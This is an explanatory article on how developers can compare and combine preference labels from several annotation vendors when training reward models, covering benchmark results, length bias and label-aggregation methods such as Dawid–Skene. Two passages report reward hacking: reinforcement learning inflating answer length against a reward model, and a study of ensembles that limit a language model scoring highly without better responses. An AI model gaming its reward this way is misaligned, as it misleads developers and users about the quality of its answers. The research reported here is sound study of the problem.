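Pooling conflicting labels appears to have lowered the score, but the size of the drop is uncertain. The published scores are consistent with a 350-pair version of JudgeBench, where 4.8 points is 17 pairs. If the English and pooled models gave different answers on 15% of the pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 1 to 9 points. Each score also comes from a single training run, which the researchers selected after trying several learning rates.

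The benchmarks are also mostly in English. A pooled model might be better at judging Korean or Chinese conversations, and NVIDIA presumably bought Translated's labels for that purpose.

### How much of the difference was about length?

The English and Multilingual models differed most in how they scored long answers. The next table shows how often each model preferred RM-Bench's concise correct responses to three kinds of incorrect response.

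| Incorrect response | English model | Multilingual model |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Verbose | 59.8% | 78.3% |
| Verbose, with headings, lists or bold text | 54.9% | 76.7% |

When both responses were concise, the two models were equally accurate. Making the incorrect response verbose lowered the English model's accuracy by 24.8 points and the Multilingual model's by 6.4. RM-Bench counts pairs as hard when the incorrect response is longer or more heavily formatted. On those pairs, the English model scored 71.1, the Multilingual model 80.0 and the pooled model 71.9. The English subsets made up four-fifths of the pooled data, so they largely determined how the pooled model treated length.

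The reward models trained on single subsets show that Scale AI's own subsets also differed a great deal from one another, so we can't conclude that Scale AI's raters like long answers and Translated's don't.

| Subset | Vendor | Extra length of preferred responses | Score on easy pairs | Score on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Scale AI | 19.4% | 94.0 | 52.2 |
| STEM | Scale AI | 10.6% | 90.6 | 70.1 |
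| General | Scale AI | 8.7% | 90.4 | 67.5 |
| Multilingual | Translated | 3.6% | 86.5 | 80.0 |

On hard pairs, reward models trained on Scale AI's different subsets scored up to 18 points apart, and the best of them scored 10 points below the model trained on the Multilingual subset. The instruction to check for comments in code probably explains part of the spread, since comments make a response longer. The subsets also had different raters. Most General raters lived in the United States, Britain or Canada, while the largest groups of Code raters were in the United States, India and Egypt. Code raters needed software engineering experience, and STEM raters needed a relevant degree. One vendor can therefore have several pools of raters with different habits.

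In the Multilingual subset, preferred responses contained 76.5% more bold text markers than rejected ones, compared with 43% to 65% more in Scale AI's subsets, so Translated's raters evidently didn't generally dislike formatted answers. Yet the reward model trained on their labels was less influenced by formatting than the English model. A developer therefore can't reliably predict a reward model's biases from simple averages of the training data.

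The raters' written justifications are also inconclusive. Words about length, such as "concise" or "detailed", appear in 21.7% of justifications in the Multilingual subset and 31% to 38% in the other subsets. But the Multilingual justifications were much shorter, averaging 144 characters compared with 223 to 247, and contained fewer keywords of every kind. Raters had to write in English, which may explain why Translated's raters wrote less.

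The vendor, the language, the prompts, the raters' qualifications and part of the guideline all changed between these subsets, so comparing their reward models cannot isolate the vendor's effect. If both vendors had labelled even a few hundred of the same pairs, the researchers could have checked whether Translated's raters really gave weaker preferences or cared less about length.

### Reward models that explain their scores

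NVIDIA also trained generative reward models, which write a critique of the responses before scoring them. Wang and colleagues report that these models adapted better to the differences between the subsets.

| Training labels | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| English subsets | 82.8 | 73.4 |
| Multilingual subset | 84.2 | 72.3 |
| All four subsets | 82.7 | 75.1 |

On JudgeBench, the pooled model now came first, but it led the English model by only about six pairs. On RM-Bench, it was still narrowly last. Pooling did less harm here than it had to the ordinary reward models, but it improved results on only one benchmark.

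A model that writes out its reasoning can apply different criteria to a coding question and a request in French, which might explain the improvement. The generative models also started from a different language model that had already been trained to reason, and they learned from the raters' helpfulness scores as well as their preferences. When the researchers started from the same Llama model as before, the pooled generative model scored 53.4 on JudgeBench, barely better than guessing. The approach also needs more than 100 times as much computing power for each judgement.

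### From reward model to language model

To see how the labels affected a finished language model, the researchers trained Llama 3.3 with reinforcement learning, using a different reward model each time. They included an older NVIDIA model in the comparison but left out the pooled reward model.

| Reward model | MT Bench | Arena Hard | WildBench | Characters per answer on Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
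| None (starting model) | 8.29 | 62.4 | 52.5 | 3,020 |
| English | 9.24 | 87.0 | 60.0 | 10,203 |
| Multilingual | 8.81 | 69.8 | 55.5 | 2,946 |
| Older NVIDIA model | 9.04 | 80.7 | 58.9 | 3,558 |

The English reward model produced the best language model on all three benchmarks, even though it tended to favor verbose wrong answers. It also made the language model's answers more than three times as long. In the English training data, preferred responses were only 9% to 19% longer than rejected ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning exploited this modest preference and made the answers far longer than any in the reward model's training data.

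It is hard to say how much of the improvement is real, because language models judged the answers on all three benchmarks and are known to favour longer ones. Length can't explain everything, since training with the older reward model produced most of the same gain on Arena Hard with answers only 18% longer than the starting model's. The researchers point out that beginners may welcome the extra explanations, and that readers can skip what they don't need.

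The comparison between the two new reward models was also uneven. Each language model was trained on prompts from its own reward model's dataset, so the one with the Multilingual reward model was trained on prompts in other languages and then tested mostly in English. The researchers also selected the version of that model from after 90 training steps, but the version with the English reward model from after 430. A developer would have picked Translated based on RM-Bench and Scale AI based on the finished language models, but neither comparison would have measured the vendors fairly.

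### Held-out raters at OpenAI

An older experiment varied the labellers but kept the guideline and the kind of task the same. For InstructGPT, in 2022, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. It split its labellers into five groups and trained each reward model on labels from four of them, leaving out a different group each time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the preferences of labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of the preferences of labellers in the group left out.

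The loss of 2.8 points suggests that the reward models had learned some habits specific to their labellers, but that most of what they learned also applied to other labellers. The result provides little evidence about using a second vendor, because the groups came from one workforce and had the same instructions. OpenAI had also selected the labellers partly for their agreement with its researchers, which would have made the groups more alike.

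OpenAI hired another set of labellers who had produced no training data and hadn't taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the original labellers did. This is some evidence that the model hadn't learned to please only the labellers OpenAI had screened, though the new labellers came from the same two suppliers.

A developer with several vendors could adapt the first test by leaving out one vendor at a time. It would also need to leave out random groups of raters within each vendor, since even that can lower accuracy by a few points. If accuracy fell by 3 points for a random group and 8 for a whole vendor, the additional 5 points would roughly measure what the vendor's raters had in common. The test works only if all the vendors label similar pairs.

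### What Meta reported about Llama 2

Meta's Llama 2 paper (2023) says that annotations from different vendors led to markedly different models, but it is referring to demonstrations, which are example answers that annotators write for a language model to imitate. Meta had collected 27,540 of them. If a vendor's writers produce dull or careless answers, the model learns to imitate those faults directly, whereas preference raters only choose between answers that a model has written. Developers therefore can't infer from this remark how much vendors of preference labels differ.

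Meta collected more than a million preference comparisons under separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. It trained a reward model for each aim because the two sometimes conflict, which may make it hard for a single model to score both well. Each model did better than the other on test comparisons for its own aim.

Meta did mix some of the data, however. The helpfulness model also learned from safety comparisons and public datasets, and about a tenth of the safety model's data concerned helpfulness. Meta found this tenth especially useful on pairs where both responses were safe, since the safety labels gave little guidance on which to prefer.

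The public datasets came from other organisations, with different raters, instructions and language models. Meta first used them to start training its reward models while it waited for its own labels. It later kept them because it saw no negative transfer, meaning that the outside labels didn't make the models worse at predicting preferences between Llama 2's responses. This suggests that mixing sources doesn't always noticeably harm a reward model. But Meta didn't report a comparison of scores with and without the outside data, and it controlled the proportions of the mixture. A developer that pools labels from two contracts, in whatever proportions they supply, may get worse results.

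### Pooling public datasets at a larger scale

*Skywork-Reward-V2* tested pooling with far more data, from over 40 public sources. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs produced a reward model no better than the one trained on a small, carefully chosen starting set. When people and AI models checked the labels against a common standard before the researchers added the data, performance kept rising with more data.

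Many of the discarded labels seem to have favoured the wrong response. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses in discarded pairs and added those pairs to the training data of their best reward model, its average score over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. With their original labels, these pairs would have counteracted correct labels in training. But AI models produced many of the original labels, so the result doesn't show how often human vendors contradict each other.

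A smaller experiment came closer to isolating the effect of instructions. The same annotators checked three similar sets of existing preference labels, with a different kind of help for each set. The researchers then added each set separately to the same starting data and trained a reward model on each combination.

| What the annotators had | Average reward model score | Gain over starting data |
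|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidance for each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also the full protocol, with search engines and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before the annotators started, the three sets had produced reward models within 0.6 points of each other, so differences between the sets are too small to explain the last gain. The annotators may have improved with practice if they used the full protocol last. Even so, the same people produced much more useful labels with better guidance and tools. If two vendors' labels perform differently, a developer should find out how the raters worked before blaming the raters.

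The researchers write that human preferences often conflict, and that a single reward model may not capture this and may come to favour certain types of response. They don't claim that curation resolves real differences of opinion. Their protocol makes annotators more consistent but may leave out minority preferences. They also cite work in which more data improved reward models on objective preferences but not on subjective ones. If that holds generally, a second vendor's labels on questions of taste may add little even when its raters are careful.

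### Human sources at the same price

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared what a fixed budget buys from different sources of preference data. They assumed that each human preference costs $1.30, based on the cost of an earlier Anthropic project. They trained three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, first to imitate the preferred responses and then with direct preference optimisation. An AI judge compared the models' responses with reference answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset.

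Two of the human sources gave opposite results. The models improved steadily with the general part of HelpSteer3 as the budget grew to $13,000, or 10,000 pairs. With Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which was taken from Reddit, all three models were worse after training. Results with HH-RLHF were reportedly between these two, even though the test questions also came from HH-RLHF. That result is less certain because an appendix lists HH-RLHF as used only for testing and as a template for synthetic data.

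SHP's labels come from Reddit votes rather than hired annotators, so a bad vendor can't explain its failure. A comment is labeled better than another on the same post if it was posted later but received a higher score. Reddit users may upvote a joke or a popular opinion, and the models also learned to write like forum commenters. Banerjee and colleagues restricted the data to four question-and-answer forums, kept only pairs with a clear difference in score and took one pair per post, but the gap remained. They conclude that how people produced the preferences and how closely the responses resemble the desired output matter at least as much as whether people were involved.

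Meta also included SHP among the public datasets it mixed into the training data for Llama 2's reward models, and noticed no harm. A dataset that works poorly as the main source of training data may be harmless in a mixture. The training method may also matter, since a reward model only has to rank Reddit comments, while the models in the newer experiment had to imitate them.

Banerjee and colleagues also mixed human and synthetic preferences at a total cost of $13,000. For nearly every model and task, the mixtures did worse on average than the better source alone. For example, summaries from Llama 3.1 trained on the mixtures won 52% to 56% of comparisons with the reference summaries, compared with 59% for human data and 72% for synthetic data.

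The test put the mixtures at a disadvantage. Synthetic pairs cost about a hundredth as much as human ones, so for the helpfulness task, spending even 5% of the budget on them bought nearly seven for each human pair. The researchers also compared each mixture with the best result from synthetic data at any of several budgets. The sources differed in their prompts and responses as well as their labels, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer mixed two vendors' judgements of the same responses.

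### The missing experiment

To measure what a second vendor contributes, a developer would have to keep the prompts and responses the same and change only who labels them. It could have vendors A and B each label the same 10,000 pairs from several domains, then have a separate group of raters at vendor A label them again. The developer could then train five kinds of reward model on these pairs.

| Labels used for each pair | What the comparison would show |
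|---|---|
| One from A's first group | The starting point |
| One from A's second group | How much results vary between groups at one vendor |
| One from A or B, chosen at random | The effect of dividing the work into batches |
| Two from A, one from each group | The benefit of a second label |
| One from A and one from B | The additional benefit, or cost, of a second vendor |

The last two rows matter most, because both models have the same pairs and the same number of labels. If the model with labels from both vendors does better than the one with two labels from A, either B's labels diluted A's source effect or they are more accurate. A sixth model trained on B's labels alone would help distinguish these explanations. If the model with labels from both vendors does worse, B's raters may be less careful or may apply a different standard. The developer could find out which by looking at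 the pairs on which the vendors disagree.

The developer should test all the models on the same reference labels, made by people who work for neither vendor. If two reward models give different answers on 15% of pairs, detecting a true 2-point difference in accuracy at two standard errors takes about 1,500 test pairs, and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 6,000. The developer should also repeat each training run several times. Finally, the developer should train a language model against each reward model, since NVIDIA's results show that this test and the test on reference labels can favour different sources.

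This design wouldn't separate the effect of the vendor from the effect of the guideline unless both vendors used the same guideline. To measure both effects, each vendor would need another group of raters working from a second guideline. If the labels changed mainly with the guideline, the developer could get the same variety from one vendor by using two guidelines.

The basic version needs 30,000 labels. At $1.30 per label, the price Banerjee and colleagues assume, these would cost $39,000, excluding calibration and the reference labels. At $10 per label, they would cost $300,000, which is still less than the $500,000 that Lambert gives for one of the smaller labelling contracts.

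## How can several vendors' labels be combined, and what does each method give up?

A developer can try to reconcile differences between its vendors by calibrating the raters before they label, or by correcting the labels or the reward models trained on them afterwards. Calibration is usually cheaper. Correcting afterwards keeps more of the vendors' independence, but most methods need some pairs that several vendors have labelled.

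### Calibrating raters before they label

To calibrate several sources, the developer writes one guideline and has raters from every source label the same trial pairs. The raters discuss the pairs they disagree on, and the developer adds the decisions to the guideline as examples. A few hundred trial pairs may be enough. Afterwards, each new pair can go to a single source.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *CHEEMS*, used a thorough version of this process to build a Chinese preference dataset and a benchmark for reward models. Two annotators independently labelled each prompt's responses and had to reach 90% agreement. They discussed their disagreements, arguing from the guideline rather than personal judgement. Cases they couldn't settle went to two other teams and finally to the algorithm developers. One team then checked 30% of the labels, a second team checked another 30%, and researchers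 validated the result. All 29 annotators belonged to one workforce, so the paper doesn't show how well the process works between vendors.

For the benchmark, different annotators compared overlapping sets of three responses, and their comparisons still conflicted with the final rankings 20% to 22% of the time, compared with 26% to 32% for GPT-4o. When the comparisons formed a circle, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A, the researchers treated the three responses as equally good. This makes the rankings consistent, but hides whether someone made a mistake or applied a different standard.

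Like GPT-4o, the annotators also slightly preferred the longer response when the difference in length was moderate. The longer responses may have been better. If they weren't, the discussions and reviews didn't remove a shared bias, which is unsurprising when everyone works from the same guideline. The review teams also agreed on the correct labels for test items, so a mistake in one of those labels could spread to all the annotators.

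Wen and colleagues don't report how accurate the labels were before and after discussion. Experiments on factual estimates give mixed results. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, let some of their 144 participants see other people's answers and revise their own. The estimates became more alike, but the group's collective error didn't improve. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds*, asked 5,180 people questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone and then agreed on an answer in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

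The results probably differed partly because people in the second experiment could exchange arguments, while those in the first saw only numbers. The groups of five also worked separately, so their errors could still partly cancel. Similarly, a developer might let raters discuss difficult pairs within each vendor but not between vendors. This is more doubtful for questions of taste, where a group may just adopt its most persuasive member's opinion.

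Calibration can add some shared error and still reduce the total, and the variance formula for numerical ratings gives the limit. If m sources label every item, their source effects contribute V/m to the error. Suppose calibration removes these effects completely, but the trainers' own mistakes add C to the shared error. Calibration then helps only if C is smaller than V/m. With the earlier illustrative value of V = 0.10, the limit is 0.10 if one source labels each item and 0.05 if two do. The limit is higher if calibration also makes raters more careful, for example by teaching them to check facts.

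### Merging several labels into one

If several sources label the same pair, the developer can take a majority vote, but this gives careless and careful sources equal weight. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed an alternative method for estimating error rates in patient records without knowing the true answers. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reviews this method and its successors. A simple version works as follows.

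1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate how often each source is right, judged by the provisional answers.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to the sources that seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

If a source is right with probability p whichever response is better, Dawid–Skene gives its vote the weight log(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.2 for a source that is right 90% of the time and 0.85 for one that is right 70% of the time. The method generally needs at least three sources that have labelled many of the same items. On three Mechanical Turk datasets that Ibrahim and colleagues cite, majority voting got 34.9%, 21.3% and 10.3% of the labels wrong, while Dawid–Skene got 30.0%, 12.0% and 7.3% wrong.

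Dawid–Skene assumes that sources' errors are independent given the correct label. Suppose vendors A and B share many workers, while vendor C has its own. A and B are each right on 80% of pairs, and their errors correlate at 0.5. C is right on 90%, and its errors are independent of theirs. A and B are then both right on 72% of pairs, both wrong on 12%, and split on 16%. C's vote matters only when they split, so the majority is right on 72% + 0.9 × 16% = 86.4% of pairs. The developer would do better using C's labels alone, which are right on 90%.

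Dawid–Skene doesn't help here. Vendors A and B agree on 84% of pairs, and C agrees with each of them on only 74%. If the vendors' errors were unrelated, those rates would imply the accuracies in the last column.

| Vendor | Actual accuracy | Dawid–Skene estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 91% |
| B | 80% | 91% |
| C | 90% | 79% |

The method therefore ranks the best vendor last. When A and B outvote C, it estimates a 97% probability that they are right, but they are right only 40% of the time. A developer who shuffles the order of the responses can't detect the mistake from the votes.

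Even if the developer knew all three accuracies, treating the votes as independent would let A and B outvote C, with a stated probability of 64% for their label. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives a more extreme example with three annotators, in which assuming independence leads to the wrong label with near-certainty even though the accuracy used for each annotator is correct.

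Reference labels for 1,000 pairs would help. A and B would outvote C on about 180 of them, and C would be right on about 108 of those, which is enough to show that the developer should side with C in these disagreements.

### Models for raters who make the same mistakes

Several newer methods drop the independence assumption. Balasubramanian and colleagues add a term for each pair of judges that tend to vote alike. If the judges' dependence is the same whichever label is correct, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for redundant agreement. This condition should roughly hold for preference labels when the responses are shown in shuffled order, since "A" and "B" are then arbitrary names. If the dependence changes with the correct label, the best rule also has to consider combinations of votes. The method beat the classical ones on three real tasks with six language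 models as judges.

Another approach puts dependent annotators into groups. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a version that finds the groups from correlations between annotators' labels, estimates one opinion per group, and then combines those opinions. In the example, A and B would form one group and C another, so the shared workers would no longer count twice. In a simulated experiment, this method outperformed methods that ignored the groups. A developer could instead treat each vendor as a group, but if vendors share workers, groups found from the labels may be more accurate. With only two groups, Dawid–Skene can't be used to estimate which is more reliable without reference labels.

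Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues (2014), in *Community-Based Bayesian Aggregation Models for Crowdsourcing*, model workers as belonging to a few types, such as careful workers, spammers or people who always give extreme scores. The model can then use the records of similar workers to estimate the reliability of someone who has labelled only a few items. Across four datasets with nearly 1.4 million labels, it was 8% more accurate on average than established methods given the same labels. But it still treats workers' errors as unrelated once the correct label is fixed. It therefore handles two raters who are each wrong on 20% of items the same way whether or not they are wrong on the same items.

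Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing*, model correlated errors. *Leveraging Instance Features for Label Aggregation in Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2022) explains that their method divides items with the same correct label into subtypes and lets each worker's accuracy vary between them. For example, raters at every vendor might do well on pairs about cooking and badly on pairs about tax. Their errors would then correlate overall, even if they were unrelated within each subject. The method had the highest mean accuracy in a comparison of ten methods on 17 real datasets. However, if most raters at every vendor choose the wrong response to tax questions, their votes alone give the method little basis for choosing the right one.

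A developer may have to recode preference labels before using such models. Which response appears as A is arbitrary, so a choice of A doesn't reveal the rater's habits. If the developer instead records whether the rater chose the longer or the shorter response, a vendor that favours length will be accurate when the longer response is better and inaccurate when it isn't, a difference that even plain Dawid–Skene can represent.

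Better formulas for combining labels can't improve accuracy much if the sources have little independent information. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven model families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On 1,000 items, the nine were together worth only about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% predicted for independent judges of the same accuracy. Across four datasets, Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of this gap between actual and predicted accuracy, even when Kohli gave both methods the correct answers.

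Human raters are probably less alike than these models. Kohli's figures for human annotators range from 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. However, the correct answer in this experiment was whatever most of 100 annotators chose, so a mistake that most people make would count as correct, and the human figures may be too high.

All these methods require several labels per item and return either a single answer or a probability for each possible answer. When vendors apply different standards, the methods treat the less common standard as error, even if the developer would have preferred it.

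### Telling the reward model who gave each label

A developer can also keep every label and train the reward model on the labels together with their sources. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the general approach, which trains one predictor while estimating each annotator's error rates. They say it often works better than merging the labels first, possibly because the predictor also learns from the content of the items. It can also compare annotators who labelled different items, if the items are similar.

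A correction for each source has to change the difference between two responses' scores. A fixed amount added to both scores would cancel out, so the developer can instead attach the correction to a feature such as length:

P(source s prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) + γₛ(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂) )

Here r is the score common to all sources, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the responses' lengths, and γₛ is source s's additional preference for length. This method corrects for only the habits the developer thinks to include. A reward model that takes the source's name as an input, alongside the prompt and response, can learn other habits too. It probably needs more labels, though.

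The labels don't determine which standard is right. In the earlier example about length, the reward difference was 1.39 for source A's labels and −0.85 for source B's. The model can fit these equally well as a common difference of 0.27 with corrections of +1.12 for A and −1.12 for B, or as a common difference of 1.39 with no correction for A and −2.23 for B. The developer has to choose the standard, for example by setting the correction for its in-house team to zero.

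The developer faces the same choice when the reward model scores new responses, because no source has labelled them. If the developer uses A's correction, A's standard applies everywhere, including in domains that A never labelled. Averaging the corrections gives a reward difference of 0.27 regardless of how many labels each source supplied, whereas the result of pooling depended on the size of each contract. A small set of reference labels could show which source's standard is closest to the one the developer intended, and that source may vary by domain.

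If source A labels all the programming questions and source B all the medical ones, the model can't separate a source's habits from what the subject requires. Shorter answers may suit medical questions, or B's raters may just like them. An overlap set, labeled by both sources and covering both subjects, distinguishes between these explanations. A few dozen pairs are enough to detect a large difference, such as A's raters choosing the longer response 80% of the time and B's 30%. Detecting a difference between 55% and 50% at two standard errors takes about 800 pairs per source, or somewhat fewer if both sources label the same pairs. The developer can avoid labeling pairs twice by assigning them at random within each subject, but then each source needs raters who can handle both subjects.

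This method corrects habits that differ between sources, but any habit they share stays in the common score. It can also remove expert knowledge. If B's raters are doctors who reject long answers because they spot errors in them, the model may record this as a dislike of length, and using A's correction would then discard the doctors' judgement. Nobody seems to have published a test of this method on preference labels from several vendors, so we don't know how often this would happen.

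### Training a reward model for each source

The developer can also train a separate reward model on each source's labels and combine the scores. It first has to put the scores on a common scale, because each model's zero point is arbitrary and some vendors' labels produce larger score differences than others. It can, for example, subtract the score of a standard response to the same prompt and divide by the typical spread of that model's scores. The developer can then take the mean of the scores, take the minimum, or subtract a penalty when the models disagree.

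The table gives invented scores from models trained on three vendors' labels. Only vendor A's raters like padding, while raters at all three vendors tend to miss confident false claims.

| Response | Model A | Model B | Model C | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Correct but padded | 2.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Confident but false | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

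The mean ranks the padded response above the short one because of A's strong preference. The minimum avoids this, and the large disagreement between the models would also be a warning to the developer. But both rules rank the false response first, and the models disagree about it only slightly. The minimum also gives every vendor a veto. If one vendor's raters reject every direct answer to a medical question, the language model will learn to avoid giving direct answers.

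*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) studied ensembles, which are groups of reward models, whose members differed only in random choices made during training. Ensembles did better than single reward models at preventing reward hacking, in which a language model finds ways to score highly without giving better responses. They worked better when their members had been pretrained separately than when they differed only in the later training on preference labels. Even separate pretraining didn't eliminate reward hacking, because all the members made similar errors.

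Models trained on different vendors' labels should differ more than the members of those ensembles, which learned from the same labels. But a developer will usually start them all from the same base model, so they may share its mistakes even if the vendors are completely independent. Using different base models may help less than it seems. The nine models in Kohli's experiment came from seven families, yet their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, and the last four models added only about 0.2 effective votes to the first five. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that language models used as judges share pretraining data and later training as well as model families. Neither paper tested reward models trained on separate vendors' labels, and those models' errors may correlate less.

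Training a separate model on each vendor's labels doesn't require vendors to label the same items, but each model learns from less data (half, with two equal contracts), so random errors affect it more. If the vendors cover different domains, a model trained only on code has little basis for scoring medical advice. When it disagrees with the medical model on medical questions, the developer learns nothing about the vendors' standards.

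### Training on one source and testing on another

A developer can use the same separate models to compare its sources by holding out some of each source's labels and measuring how well every model predicts every source's held-out labels. The following figures are invented.

| Reward model trained on | Accuracy on A's test labels | Accuracy on B's test labels |
|---|---|---|
| A's labels | 75% | 66% |
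| B's labels | 68% | 70% |

Each column compares the two models on the same test labels. On A's labels, the model trained on A leads by 7 points, and on B's labels the model trained on B leads by 4. These leads measure what each model learned that is specific to its source. The 9-point drop from A to B across the first row is harder to interpret, because B's labels may be noisier and therefore harder for any model to predict.

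Random errors in the test labels make the leads look smaller. If a share f of the labels is flipped at random, a lead is multiplied by 1 − 2f, so with 20% flipped, a true lead of 10 points looks like 6. If a vendor labels the test set carelessly, a developer could see small leads and wrongly conclude that the developer's sources agree.

Wen and colleagues trained reward models from the same 72-billion-parameter base model on 13 existing public preference datasets, then tested each model on their own annotators' labels for Chinese conversations. On prompts from real users, the models agreed with the annotators on 48.7% to 74.9% of comparisons. A model trained on the researchers' own human labels agreed on 82.3%. The annotators followed the same protocol for the training and test labels, so some of that lead probably reflects a shared standard rather than better labels.

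The prompts and languages also varied, which can produce a gap even if the raters don't differ. One dataset, HH-RLHF-cn, appears from its name to be a Chinese version of another, HH-RLHF. The model trained on HH-RLHF scored 74.0%, and the one trained on HH-RLHF-cn scored 64.6%. If both datasets contain the same judgements, none of that 9-point difference comes from the raters.

A small gap is also ambiguous, because labels from two vendors that share a bias will predict each other very well. The developer therefore still needs reference labels.

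A developer that trusts one source more than another can train a reward model on the trusted source's labels and use it to filter the other's. Wen and colleagues did this with about 38,000 human comparisons and 332,000 from GPT-4o, using the model trained on human labels to resolve inconsistencies in GPT-4o's labels. RewardBench, in the table, is an English benchmark from other researchers.

| Training labels | RewardBench | Chinese test, public prompts | Chinese test, users' prompts |
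|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 89.7% | 85.2% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o, unfiltered | 82.2% | 77.8% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4o, filtered | 90.9% | 83.7% | 82.1% |
| Human and filtered GPT-4o* | 91.9% | 85.7% | 83.2% |

*Also balanced so that the preferred response was longer about as often as it was shorter in GPT-4o's comparisons.

Filtering made GPT-4o's labels much more useful. But adding the filtered labels to the human labels improved results on the Chinese test by less than a point, even though there were almost nine times as many filtered labels as human ones. Filtering tends to remove labels that contradict the trusted source, including any that would have corrected its mistakes. If a developer filtered vendor B's labels with a model trained on vendor A's, the remaining labels would mostly be more examples of A's standard. The larger gain on RewardBench suggests that the extra examples can still help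 on unfamiliar prompts.

### Removing differences early or late

Calibrating raters to a shared guideline saves money because each pair then needs only one label, but it can remove a difference before anyone finds out which source was right. Suppose vendor A's raters notice security flaws that vendor B's raters miss in the same code. If B's raters dominate the discussion and their rule goes into the guideline, both vendors will overlook such flaws from then on. No method for combining labels can recover A's original judgements if nobody recorded them.

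Correcting the labels later keeps such differences, but costs more if every pair needs several labels. An overlap set is much cheaper, but it mainly shows the vendors' average habits and can't be used to correct individual mistakes on pairs outside it.

A developer can get some of both benefits by having its vendors label the overlap set before their raters discuss anything, and keeping those first labels even if the raters later change their minds. An expert can then check the disputed pairs before the developer decides which vendor's rule to teach. Corrections estimated from these first labels will no longer fit once the raters are calibrated, so the developer also needs to include a few duplicate pairs in each later batch.
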